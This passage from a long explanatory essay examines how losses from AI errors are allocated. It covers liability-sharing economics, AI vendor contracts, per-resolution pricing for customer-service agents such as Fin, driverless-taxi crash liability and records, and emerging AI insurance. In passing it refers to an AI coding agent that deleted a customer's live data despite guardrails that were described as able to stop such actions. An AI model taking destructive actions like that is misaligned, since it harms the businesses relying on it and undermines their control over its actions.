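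A simple version shows how large that part should be. Suppose the seller pays a share *w* of every loss. It can prevent *x* dollars of expected loss a year by spending *x*²/(2*A*), so each further dollar of prevention costs more than the last, and a larger *A* means cheaper precautions. Preventing the next dollar costs *x*/*A* and saves the seller *w*, so it stops at *x* = *wA*. The buyer bears the remaining share and has a similar cost, with *B* in place of *A*, so it prevents (1 − *w*)*B*. The combined gain, after subtracting the cost of precautions, is largest when

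*w* = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

The seller's share should match its share of the power to prevent losses. If *A* is $300,000 and *B* is $100,000, the seller should pay 75%:

| Share the seller pays | Loss the seller prevents | Loss the buyer prevents | Cost of precautions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 50% | $150,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 75% | $225,000 | $25,000 | $87,500 | $162,500 |
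| 100% | $300,000 | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

If both sides took every worthwhile precaution, the net gain would be $200,000. No value of *w* achieves this, because raising one side's incentive lowers the other's.

For AI, this theory predicts partial guarantees, with the seller paying a larger share when it controls more of the risk, rather than the near-total absence of guarantees. In the example, even a small guarantee is better than none, and the same is true whenever the seller can take useful precautions. Railway had a useful precaution available, as it showed when it made deletions reversible.

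The model leaves out the cost of administering the guarantee. Raising the seller's share from zero to 75% gains $112,500 a year, but someone has to check the agent's work, and the two companies have to settle disputes over who caused each loss. If that costs more than $112,500 a year, they are better off with no guarantee. Cloud companies avoid most of this cost because their servers record outages automatically.

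### What AI contracts contain

Surveys suggest that AI companies promise less than other sellers of online software, but those sellers don't promise much either. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites figures from TermScout, a company that analyzes contracts. Standing Counsel, a legal website, gives secondhand figures for warranties that a product will work as documented.

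| Share of contracts or vendors | AI | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the seller's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Include a performance warranty tied to documentation | 17% | 42% |

The importance of these gaps depends on how many contracts were compared. With 100 of each kind, the gaps of six or seven percentage points could easily be due to chance, but the 25-point gap in warranties almost certainly wouldn't be.

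Liability caps are normal outside AI too. Common Paper, which tracks software contracts, finds that 96% of them limit general liability to the fees paid. AI companies seem to have adopted the usual software contract and removed some of its warranties.

A documentation warranty can matter even though it doesn't guarantee correct answers. Crane pointed out that Cursor's documentation described guardrails that "can stop" actions destructive to live systems. Anysphere's terms disclaim all warranties. If they had included a documentation warranty, PocketOS might have had a claim, though Anysphere could have replied that "can" is not a promise.

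According to *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, outsourcing companies accept responsibility for their staff's performance through warranties, indemnities and SLAs, while contracts for ready-made AI agents typically promise only availability. The firm suggests that AI companies sell the finished service instead of access to an agent, or add targets for error rates and turnaround time to their existing contracts. It also recommends giving customers the right to audit the agent's activity.

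Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated customers are asking for performance warranties and for liability tied to outcomes. Sellers resist some of these requests, but the firm thinks the balance is slowly shifting. Thoughtriver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) says that restrictions on training data are becoming standard, while accuracy warranties and liability for false answers are still in dispute. Both firms sell contract advice or tools, so they have an interest in stressing what is left to negotiate.

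### Which explanations hold up

The most common explanation for the missing guarantee is that wrong behavior is hard to define. That explains why no company promises good answers in general, since even Anthropic struggled to recognize degraded ones, but not why companies don't make narrower promises, such as one that an agent won't delete live data without approval. Outsourcing companies agree on measures of quality even for work with no single right answer.

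The buyer's control over prompts, tools and permissions better explains why contracts for agents don't cover behavior. A company that insured its customers against deletions would attract those who are careless with access keys, much as hourly engine contracts may have attracted airlines that work their engines hard. An outsourcing company faces less of this risk because it trains its own staff and directs their work. But the buyer's influence can't explain why Anthropic owed nothing in 2025, when its own infrastructure caused every fault.

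AI companies have a good reason to refuse full compensation for degraded answers, because one fault can affect many customers at once. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, whereas the clerks at an outsourcing company rarely all start making the same mistake at the same time. Cloud outages also affect many customers together, and cloud companies respond by keeping credits small. A 10% credit for degraded answers would cost an AI company no more than a 10% credit for an outage affecting the same customers.

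Bargaining power explains less than it seems to about why AI contracts don't guarantee behavior. AI companies are short of computing capacity, so they can often sell everything they have without improving their terms. But a powerful seller can still profit from a guarantee. If the guarantee is worth five cents per task to the buyer and costs the seller three, the seller can raise its price by five cents and keep the extra two. Sellers of ordinary software also cap their liability, even though they have no capacity shortage. And AI companies already give uncapped copyright indemnities despite the shortage. Scarcity may still delay guarantees, since a company with more customers than it can serve has little reason to work out a complicated new contract.

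Some buyers do now ask for terms on AI behavior, at least large companies with good lawyers. Smaller customers usually accept standard terms, and many rely on people to check the AI's work. If a check takes three minutes and the reviewer earns $30 an hour, each check costs $1.50. For the careful seller's agent in the earlier example, that is three times the expected loss it could prevent. Faegre Drinker adds that the financial benefit of an agent comes from letting it work alone. A check also has to happen before the agent acts, and PocketOS had only nine seconds to make one.

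The evidence therefore suggests that AI contracts leave out behavior mainly because it is hard to verify failures and decide who caused them. Because failures can affect many customers at once and their rates are uncertain, a seller that did offer a guarantee would keep the payouts low. This explanation can be tested. If it is right, payment for results should appear first where the seller runs most of the process and both sides can easily check the outcome.

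## Customer-service agents paid per resolved case

Some companies that sell AI agents for customer service already charge for results. The company using the agent pays a fixed fee for each customer problem the agent solves, and usually pays nothing if the agent has to bring in a person.

Fin, one such agent, costs $0.99 per resolved conversation. Buyers who use it with another company's help-desk software pay at least $49 a month, which includes the first 50 resolutions. Fin's maker, formerly called Intercom, renamed itself after the product, but its legal terms still use the old name. Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy the company for about $3.6 billion.

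### What counts as a resolution

Intercom counts a case as resolved by Fin when, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second outcome an "assumed resolution" and records it after 24 hours of silence. The table follows Intercom's rules and the examples in Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, an Intercom help page.

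| What happens | Does the buyer pay? |
|---|---|
| The customer writes "OK, thanks" | Yes |
| The customer says nothing more for 24 hours after an answer | Yes |
| The customer leaves frustrated, without asking for more help | Yes |
| The customer asks for a person | No |
| The customer asks for a person, but gives up when Fin first asks for more details | Yes, if the buyer has switched on the setting that collects details |
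| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | No |
| The customer comes back to the same conversation for more help | No, Intercom deducts the fee |
| Fin follows the buyer's written procedure and hands the case to staff | Yes |

Silence is hard to interpret because people close a chat window both when they have their answer and when they give up. Many do so once they have their answer, so a seller that charged only for explicit thanks would often go unpaid for successful work. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes the fee as due only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, but the current definition is clearly broader. The deduction for returning customers applies only within the same conversation, so if a customer gives up and phones the company instead, the buyer would apparently still owe $0.99.

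### Who decides

Intercom applies these rules automatically, and the buyer can open every conversation it paid for. Its rival Zendesk says that a separate AI model also has to confirm each resolution before the buyer pays for it (Zendesk, 2026). Under an earlier version of its rules, *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, Zendesk normally ran this check for its more advanced agents two hours after the first message in a chat, or 72 hours after the first email. Prices started at $1.50 per resolution in April 2025, as Kirkpatrick (2025) reported in *Will Zendesk’s Resolutions-Driven Strategy Resonate With Customers?* In November 2026 Zendesk announced plans in which buyers set a budget for outcomes, but Zendesk still evaluates which outcomes count.

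Zendesk complains that the definition of a resolution "varies wildly" across the market, and its own has changed too. Since May 2026 it has separated "verified" resolutions, which passed the check, from "contained" ones, which the agent handled without human help but without that confirmation. Buyers pay only for verified resolutions, but the resolution rate on their dashboard now includes both kinds, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). If an agent had 50 verified and 15 contained resolutions in 100 conversations, its rate would have risen from 50% to 65% without any change in its work.

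Sierra, another seller of customer-service agents, negotiates what counts as an outcome. Its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* promises to agree on the criteria in advance and, in most cases, to charge nothing if a person has to take over. An outcome can also be a sale or a canceled subscription that the agent wins back. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) warns that this pricing works only if the software acts largely alone and both sides can tell that it produced the result. Otherwise, they face "an endless debate" over who deserves the credit.

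### What the guarantees pay

One of Intercom's two promises about Fin's performance is a refund for new customers. Under Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025), a dissatisfied buyer can cancel within 90 days and recover its Fin fees, up to $1 million, if it has used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations. Intercom advertises the refund as "no questions asked", and the buyer doesn't have to prove that Fin performed badly. But the terms exclude buyers on promotional plans and limit each buyer to one claim. They also allow Intercom to reject claims made in bad faith and withdraw the offer at any time.

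Few buyers will come near the $1 million ceiling, since reaching it at $0.99 each would take more than a million resolutions in 90 days. A company with 10,000 resolutions would get back $9,900, even if one of those resolutions had cost the company $50,000.

The second promise is closer to a behavioral guarantee. Fin offers to pay $1 million if its agent resolves less than 65% of a buyer's conversations, the rate the company's own studies found for human staff. The buyer must have more than 250,000 conversations a month, be in North America or Europe, run Fin on Intercom's or Zendesk's software, and not have used the company's other promotions. The rate covers only live chat and email, according to Parker's *What is the Fin Guarantee?* The public description leaves out the period over which Intercom measures the rate.

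For the smallest eligible buyer, the $1 million guarantee is worth about six months of fees. If Fin resolved 65% of that buyer's 250,000 monthly conversations, the fees at list price would be about $161,000 a month. Intercom probably won't have to pay the guarantee often, because Fin's reported average resolution rate is 76%.

Smaller rivals offer guarantees with different terms. Fini (2024) lets large new customers cancel and owe nothing for the first 90 days if its agent resolves less than 90% of "eligible" queries, and also sets a standard for customer satisfaction. The exclusions can matter more than the percentage. Richpanel's *Trust · Guarantee* excludes conversations outside the tasks agreed at the start, those affected by another company's outage, and those the buyer told the agent to pass to a person. If only 60% of a buyer's cases are eligible, an agent can meet a 90% guarantee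 by resolving 54% of all cases.

Neither these promises nor Intercom's SLA covers the cost of a wrong answer. Under the SLA, which is in Intercom's *Terms & Policies*, Fin is up whenever it "can generate text responses to customer inquiries", whether or not they are correct. A clause elsewhere in Intercom's terms excludes AI products from every SLA, so it is unclear whether a buyer could claim even for downtime.

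### A $0.99 fee and a $50,000 mistake

Suppose that once in 100,000 cases Fin makes a mistake that costs the buyer $50,000, for example by giving a thief access to a customer's account. The expected loss is $0.50 per case, about half the fee. Fin may still be a good deal. If a case costs $5 when a person handles it, the buyer saves $3.51 by using Fin after allowing for the expected loss, and that doesn't count the expensive mistakes people also make.

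But Intercom has almost no direct financial stake in that $0.50. In a million resolved cases, about ten such mistakes would cost the buyer $500,000. Intercom would collect $990,000 in fees and forfeit at most $9.90. It might forfeit nothing, because a thief who gets into the account may well thank Fin, which would make the case a confirmed resolution. A customer who receives too large a refund has no reason to complain. The wrong answer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* would probably have counted as a resolution too, at least at first.

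The seller can even lose money by making its agent more cautious. Suppose a new check makes Fin pass an extra 1% of those million cases to staff and prevents nine of the ten mistakes. The buyer spends $50,000 on staff to handle the extra 10,000 cases but saves $9,900 in fees and avoids $450,000 in losses. Intercom loses the $9,900 and gains only the buyer's goodwill.

The 65% guarantee doesn't change this. A buyer with 250,000 cases a month would expect 30 such mistakes a year, costing $1.5 million. Even if the mistakes became 100 times as common, they would affect only 0.1% of cases, so they could lower the resolution rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

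Paying per resolution is still better for the buyer than paying per token, because it gives the seller a reason to fix everyday failures, which are the ones customers complain about.

### How paying for one task can harm another

Economists have studied this problem in ordinary jobs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more at the expense of quality, or neglect the machines they share.

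Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for a worker's attention. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the work well.

A simple version of their model applies to Fin. Suppose the seller puts effort *r* into resolving more cases and effort *s* into preventing rare mistakes, and its cost *C* depends only on the total. The buyer pays a fixed fee *F*, plus *a* for each unit of the first kind of effort and *b* for each unit of the second. The seller's profit is

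*F* + *ar* + *bs* − *C*(*r* + *s*)

An extra hour costs the seller the same on either task, so the seller spends every hour on the one that pays more. It will work on both only if the pay rate for resolving cases, *a*, equals the rate for preventing rare mistakes, *b*. If the buyer can't measure prevention, *b* is zero, and any payment for resolutions draws effort away from prevention. A buyer who needs both may do better with a flat fee, if the seller would do a decent job without a bonus.

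The buyer could make *b* positive by charging the seller for each mistake, but the number of mistakes in a year depends heavily on luck. A buyer with 100,000 cases a year expects one $50,000 mistake on average, but has a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the buyer has to compensate a cautious seller for this uncertainty, by an amount that rises with the variance of the seller's pay.

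This incentive can be strong. Suppose Intercom's engineers can spend a month either raising the resolution rate by one percentage point or halving the number of $50,000 mistakes. For a buyer with a million cases a year, including those Fin doesn't resolve, the first project saves about $40,000 in staff costs after fees and earns Intercom $9,900. The second saves the buyer $250,000 and earns Intercom less than $5. In practice the choice is less stark because some work does both. For example, a model that understands the refund policy better should resolve more cases and make fewer mistakes.

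Fin's sales version has a similar problem. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin classifies a prospective customer as meeting the buyer's criteria, but $0.99 when Fin rejects one. Intercom therefore earns about ten times as much if Fin accepts a doubtful prospect, though the buyer can limit this by writing strict criteria.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also encourage a task by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. Intercom does this, perhaps unintentionally, when it charges $0.99 for a handoff that the buyer's procedure requires. If the procedure sends every refund above $500 to staff, Intercom earns the same fee whether Fin settles the refund or hands it over. Intercom then has no reason to make Fin keep the case, but the buyer pays both Intercom and its own staff.

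A buyer could also use restrictions instead of incentives, for example by not letting Fin issue large refunds. Or the buyer could split the work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest for jobs that combine different kinds of tasks, and pay per resolution for simple questions but a flat fee for disputes.

### Repeat business, audits and quality scores

Sellers also have reasons outside the contract to prevent serious mistakes. Sierra argues that it loses customers and profit margin if its agent doesn't deliver, in a way that companies charging for usage don't. It gives no figures, but the argument is plausible for large buyers. A company with three million cases a year would surely notice 30 mistakes costing $1.5 million, and Intercom would risk losing a contract worth around $2 million a year. But a company with 10,000 cases a year would see only one such mistake a decade.

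Audits give buyers some protection against paying for cases the agent didn't resolve. Intercom's buyers can check each charge, and in May 2026 Zendesk (2026) added a table of the tickets it counts as resolutions. In a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, a buyer who had checked 100 tickets reported that the software had not really resolved about 30% of them. The complaint concerned automatic replies that suggest help articles. Under Zendesk's published rules, a ticket that got one of these replies could count as resolved if the customer opened an article and nobody replied within 72 hours, even if the staff were just busy.

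One customer's check is weak evidence of how common the problem was, but it shows that a buyer can find frequent billing errors by reading a small sample. A mistake that happens once in 100,000 cases would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in the same sample.

Automated quality scores avoid this sampling problem. Zendesk's Quality Score, announced in May 2026, is meant to analyze every conversation, whether a person or an AI agent handled it. That should help buyers find rude, irrelevant or incomplete answers that a small audit would miss. Rare mistakes are harder to catch if the evidence lies outside the conversation. For example, Zendesk's billing check evaluates the text, where a refund sent to the wrong account could look normal.

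Zendesk's announcements don't include an error rate for the model that confirms resolutions, and the company earns more when that model confirms more of them. If the model caught a $50,000 mistake, Zendesk would lose only the fee for that case. The buyer could still use the warning to change the agent's permissions or find another supplier.

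## Driverless taxis: operators that carry their own crash losses

A driverless-taxi company can lose far more than the fare when its AI makes a mistake. If one of its cars injures a cyclist, the company or its insurer has to pay for the harm, which may cost thousands of times the fare. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and publishes far more data than its competitors.

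### Why a crash has a price

The operator pays either crash claims directly or an insurance premium based on the claims the insurer expects. No contract lists a price for each crash. California requires operators to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds.

Crashes suit this arrangement. A collision is easy to define, the car's cameras record it, and US regulators have required operators to report crashes since 2021. The company logs every mile, so an insurer can calculate a crash rate. Courts and insurers also have long experience valuing a broken leg or a crushed door.

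Responsibility is easier to assign for a driverless taxi than for an office agent. Waymo writes the software, chooses the sensors, decides where the cars drive and is responsible for maintaining them, even if contractors do some of the work. The passenger does little more than choose a destination. Some double moral hazard remains, because passengers can leave their seat belts off. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes and found an unbelted occupant in five of the 33 occupied cars.

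Insurers still have to divide the blame between Waymo and other road users. Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, judged the Waymo car to be the main cause, or possibly the main cause, in only ten of the 64 crashes.

The injured cyclist also never agreed to Waymo's terms of service, so those terms can't limit the cyclist's rights in the way an AI company's contract can cap what it owes a business customer. The operator therefore bears close to the full cost of the harm it causes other road users. Very few AI contracts place that much liability on the AI company.

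### What the insurance claims show

Liability claims are the most direct evidence of what this risk costs. In December 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re released a study of claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. According to Waymo (2024), the human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. The 95% intervals in the table account for chance variation in Waymo's small number of claims but treat the human figures as exact.

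| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

Waymo also had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models with modern safety features, so newer cars alone can't explain the result. But Waymo supplied the data on its own cars, and its employees wrote the study with Swiss Re employees. Both injury claims were still open, so nobody knew what they would cost.

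Suppose an injury claim costs $50,000 on average and a property claim $7,000. At the rates in the table, liability would cost about 7.3 cents a mile for human drivers and 0.6 cents for Waymo. At 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, the lower rate would save $13 million a year.

The saving would be smaller if each claim against Waymo cost more, which is plausible because juries may be harder on a large company than on an ordinary driver. If the average injury claim cost five times as much, a 92% cut in the number of claims would reduce their total cost by only 60%. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an insurers' association, wants credible data on the size and causes of claims and on repair costs, as well as on the number of claims, before insurers charge less for automated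 miles.

### The safety record to June 2026

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from the crash reductions it published.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
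|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between three serious crashes and 58, even though three is a small number. The true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%, calculated by the method used for the claims.

Many of Waymo's remaining injury crashes would cost it little. In 88 of them, one vehicle rear-ended another, and the driver behind is usually liable. Waymo doesn't say how often its car was in front, but in the IIHS sample of two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another driver hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit the other vehicle twice.

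The IIHS study is an independent check, although it too relies on Waymo's mileage figures. It covers about 50 million driverless miles through 2024. Operators had to report even trivial scrapes, while people often don't report real crashes, so comparing raw counts would overstate Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers. The three researchers therefore read every crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer injury crashes.

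The 81% and Waymo's own 82% agree partly by coincidence. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark is 1.49. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. IIHS uses whole urban areas and leaves out Waymo crashes too minor for a police report. Both methods are defensible, but an insurer that combined one study's benchmark with the other's crash count would set the wrong price.

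Two other features of the data favor Waymo. Nearly half of the cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt, and neither comparison includes freeways.

The results also don't transfer to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco by Waymo and its main rival there, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). It put Waymo at 14.1 crashes per million miles, close to the 15.5 for human-driven Ubers, and Cruise at about 60. Cruise had driven only 730,000 miles, but minor crashes are common enough that an insurer could already have charged the two companies different rates.

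Crash risk is harder to price in a new city. Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time by chance. When a company has little claims data, insurers use credibility weighting, which averages the company's claim rate with a broader one and gives the company's rate more weight as data accumulates. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this method to driverless cars that move into new conditions. If an insurer gave equal weight to Waymo's rate of 0.08 injury claims per million miles and the human rate of 1.03, it would start with a rate of 0.55 and lower the price as Waymo drove more miles without injury claims.

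### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

Deaths are too rare for this record to show whether driverless taxis are less deadly than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take only a few million miles.

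Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than setting an upper bound on it. The random error in a count of *x* deaths is about √*x*, so the 95% margin of error, as a share of the count, is 1.96/√*x*. A 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would drive about 8.8 billion miles before that many occurred.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. That still holds, since Waymo built up most of its miles by carrying the public. But Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and its total is now almost exactly the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation.

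That doesn't show that Waymo's death rate is below the human one, because the calculation assumes no deaths. IIHS found no fatal crashes through 2024, but in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. If that crash counts, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Blame may be equally unclear in later cases. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas that August; police said another car struck the man first.

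The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets. In the areas IIHS studied, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes for every 100 million miles. At that rate, a human fleet would have had about six such crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so a record of two would just miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo says it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it reports them only together with serious injuries.

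A large safety improvement takes far fewer miles to prove than a small one. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the national figure, 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing that it was safer than human drivers. At its recent pace, Waymo would reach that mileage around the end of 2027. If its rate were only 20% below the national figure, it would need about 11 billion miles for a similar chance. These figures pool the miles from many versions of the software, and a bad update could make the next version worse than the average.

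Insurers can therefore use current mileage to price property damage, ordinary injuries and, across the whole fleet, serious injuries. They have to rely partly on judgment to price deaths, but they can still cover them because deaths make up a small share of claims and insurers can limit how much they pay for each crash.

### When the car belongs to someone else

Carmakers have been more cautious about cars they sell to private owners. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, but Volvo was years away from selling such a car. Mercedes-Benz was the first to make a similar commitment for a system on the market, Drive Pilot, which it launched in Germany in 2022.

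Mercedes accepted responsibility for crashes that its Drive Pilot system caused while driving, but only under narrow conditions. At launch, the system worked only in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometers per hour. The driver could look away from the road but had to take over within about ten seconds of a warning. A driver who slept through the warning would be responsible for any resulting crash. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD went further, though on a smaller risk, by offering to pay for crashes that its automatic parking system causes in China.

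These limits deal with the same problem as the conditions in an engine contract. A private owner can skip maintenance, leave a sensor dirty or ignore an update, and the maker may never find out. The limits also keep speeds low, so most crashes will be cheap.

A carmaker may have to pay for a crash even without such a promise. Tesla's standard driver-assistance systems require the driver to pay attention, and the company holds the driver responsible. But in August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone while using Autopilot. The jury awarded $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

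British law spares the victim this kind of dispute. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes a crash while legally driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone injured, including the person in the driver's seat. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the carmaker.

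Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist who is owed £200,000. The car's insurer pays the cyclist, then claims the £200,000 from the carmaker. The insurer still has to prove under ordinary law that the carmaker was at fault or that the car was defective. But it is better equipped to do this than the cyclist, because it has engineers, lawyers and many similar claims to compare, and the cyclist has no access to the car's data.

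The act also gives owners a reason to be careful. An insurer can refuse to compensate an owner whose injuries resulted from banned changes to the software or from failing to install an update the owner should have known was critical to safety. If either causes injury to someone else, the insurer pays that person and can recover the money from the owner.

### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

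Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The state said that the cars weren't safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. It later admitted submitting a false report that left out the dragging.

| Consequence | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the injured woman, according to press reports | $8 million to $12 million |
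| State and federal penalties | $2.1 million |
| GM's 2023 charge for halting operations and delaying a new vehicle | $500 million |

GM's charge was at least 40 times the reported settlement. Even if an insurer had paid the woman in full, ordinary liability insurance would not have covered the lost business. Cruise also cut about a quarter of its staff that December. A year later GM stopped funding the taxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The collision doesn't explain all of this, since GM also blamed competition and the cost of expanding. Cruise's handling of the investigation also made the suspension worse, so it wasn't a penalty for the crash alone.

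Still, the threat of losing a permit gives an operator a much stronger reason to prevent terrible crashes than liability claims do. In the earlier example, cutting claims from the human rate to Waymo's saved $13 million a year. GM's $500 million charge equals almost 40 years of those savings.

The threat is much less predictable than an insurance premium, though. Cruise's high rate of minor crashes would have raised its premiums from the start, but it kept its permits until one shocking case. That gives operators a strong incentive to avoid dramatic failures and also tempts them to hide the ones that happen, as Cruise's false report shows.

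## Insurance for AI errors

An insurer can cover losses from AI errors that an AI company won't cover on its own. It can reimburse the AI company for compensation promised to customers, cover the customers' losses directly, or pay claims that third parties bring against either business. An insurer may accept a risk that the AI company refuses, because the insurer can spread the risk over many models and industries and charge careless customers more.

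The market is small and young. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, sold its first AI policy in 2018. Most of its competitors started in 2025 or 2026.

### What the policies pay for

Munich Re's aiSure comes closest to a behavioral guarantee. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a company that guarantees its fraud detector will catch every fraudulent transaction. If the detector misses one, Munich Re pays the customer's loss, and nobody has to prove legal fault. To set the premium, Munich Re examines how the company built and updates the model, then uses past results to estimate how often the model will underperform. The insurer Mosaic offers up to €15 million of cover in partnership with aiSure. The Royal Gazette reports that the accuracy threshold varies by model.

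Insuring a fraud detector works because the bank eventually learns which transactions were fraudulent, so both sides can count the errors. But Munich Re describes AI insurance as suited to frequent, inexpensive errors that add up. Insurers can use a detector's past accuracy to predict its accuracy next month, but that record is little help in estimating the risk of a disaster that happens once in 100,000 tasks.

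Armilla sells liability insurance through Lloyd's, a London market where groups of investors back insurance policies. Armilla (2026) lists cover for third-party claims over inaccurate answers, output that is defamatory or reveals confidential information, wrong decisions by AI agents, and property damage. If PocketOS had held this insurance, the policy might have paid the car rental companies' claims over their missing bookings, but not necessarily PocketOS's own cost of rebuilding the data.

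The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, combines insurance with AIUC-1, a safety standard it wrote. An AI company that passes an audit against the standard can offer its customers the certificate and an insurance policy. According to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiles startups, the policy covers false answers, data leaks, copyright claims and harmful use of tools.

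Cowbell's policy for small American businesses, launched on November 10, 2026, addresses AI agents most directly. It covers a business's own losses as well as claims by others. The policy can pay when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or gives unsafe answers. It can also cover the bill if an agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps buying computing time. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that the policy is "non-admitted". State regulators don't approve the wording or price of such policies, and state guarantee funds generally won't pay the claims if the insurer fails.

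| Insurer | What triggers payment | Highest advertised limit | Evidence the insurer uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, with Mosaic | The model misses an agreed performance target | €15 million | Past results and a review of how the model was built |
| Armilla | Someone makes a claim over the AI system's errors or output | $25 million per company | Independent evaluation of the system |
| AIUC | False answers, leaks, copyright claims or harmful tool use | $50 million | An AIUC-1 audit and tests every three months |
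| Cowbell | The agent exceeds its authority, skips an approval or causes other listed incidents | None given at launch | How the business monitors and restricts its agents |

Harbor, a San Francisco startup, announced $10 million in funding in October 2026. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), it wants to monitor every agent a company runs in real time, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Monitoring would make failures much easier to observe. But $10 million would pay for only 200 losses of $50,000, even if Harbor spent none of it on operations.

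Insurers advertise what they cover in more detail than what they exclude. According to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*, the Mosaic policy leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to other insurance. AgentInsured EU's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* reports that Armilla does not cover AI used for medical diagnosis or mental health.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI risks. Insurers claimed to cover the risk in just over half of the cases where they had taken a public position, but the researchers warn that the contracts would probably provide cover in fewer cases than the marketing suggests.

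Even less is known about paid claims. None of the AI insurers that Leung and colleagues studied had published its claims history. Armilla and AIUC had been selling AI liability policies for less than two years, and Munich Re doesn't report aiSure's losses separately. Cowbell's examples of an agent paying canceled orders or filing tax returns with outdated rates are illustrations, not claims it has paid. Buyers therefore can't tell how often these policies pay or insurers dispute claims.

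### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

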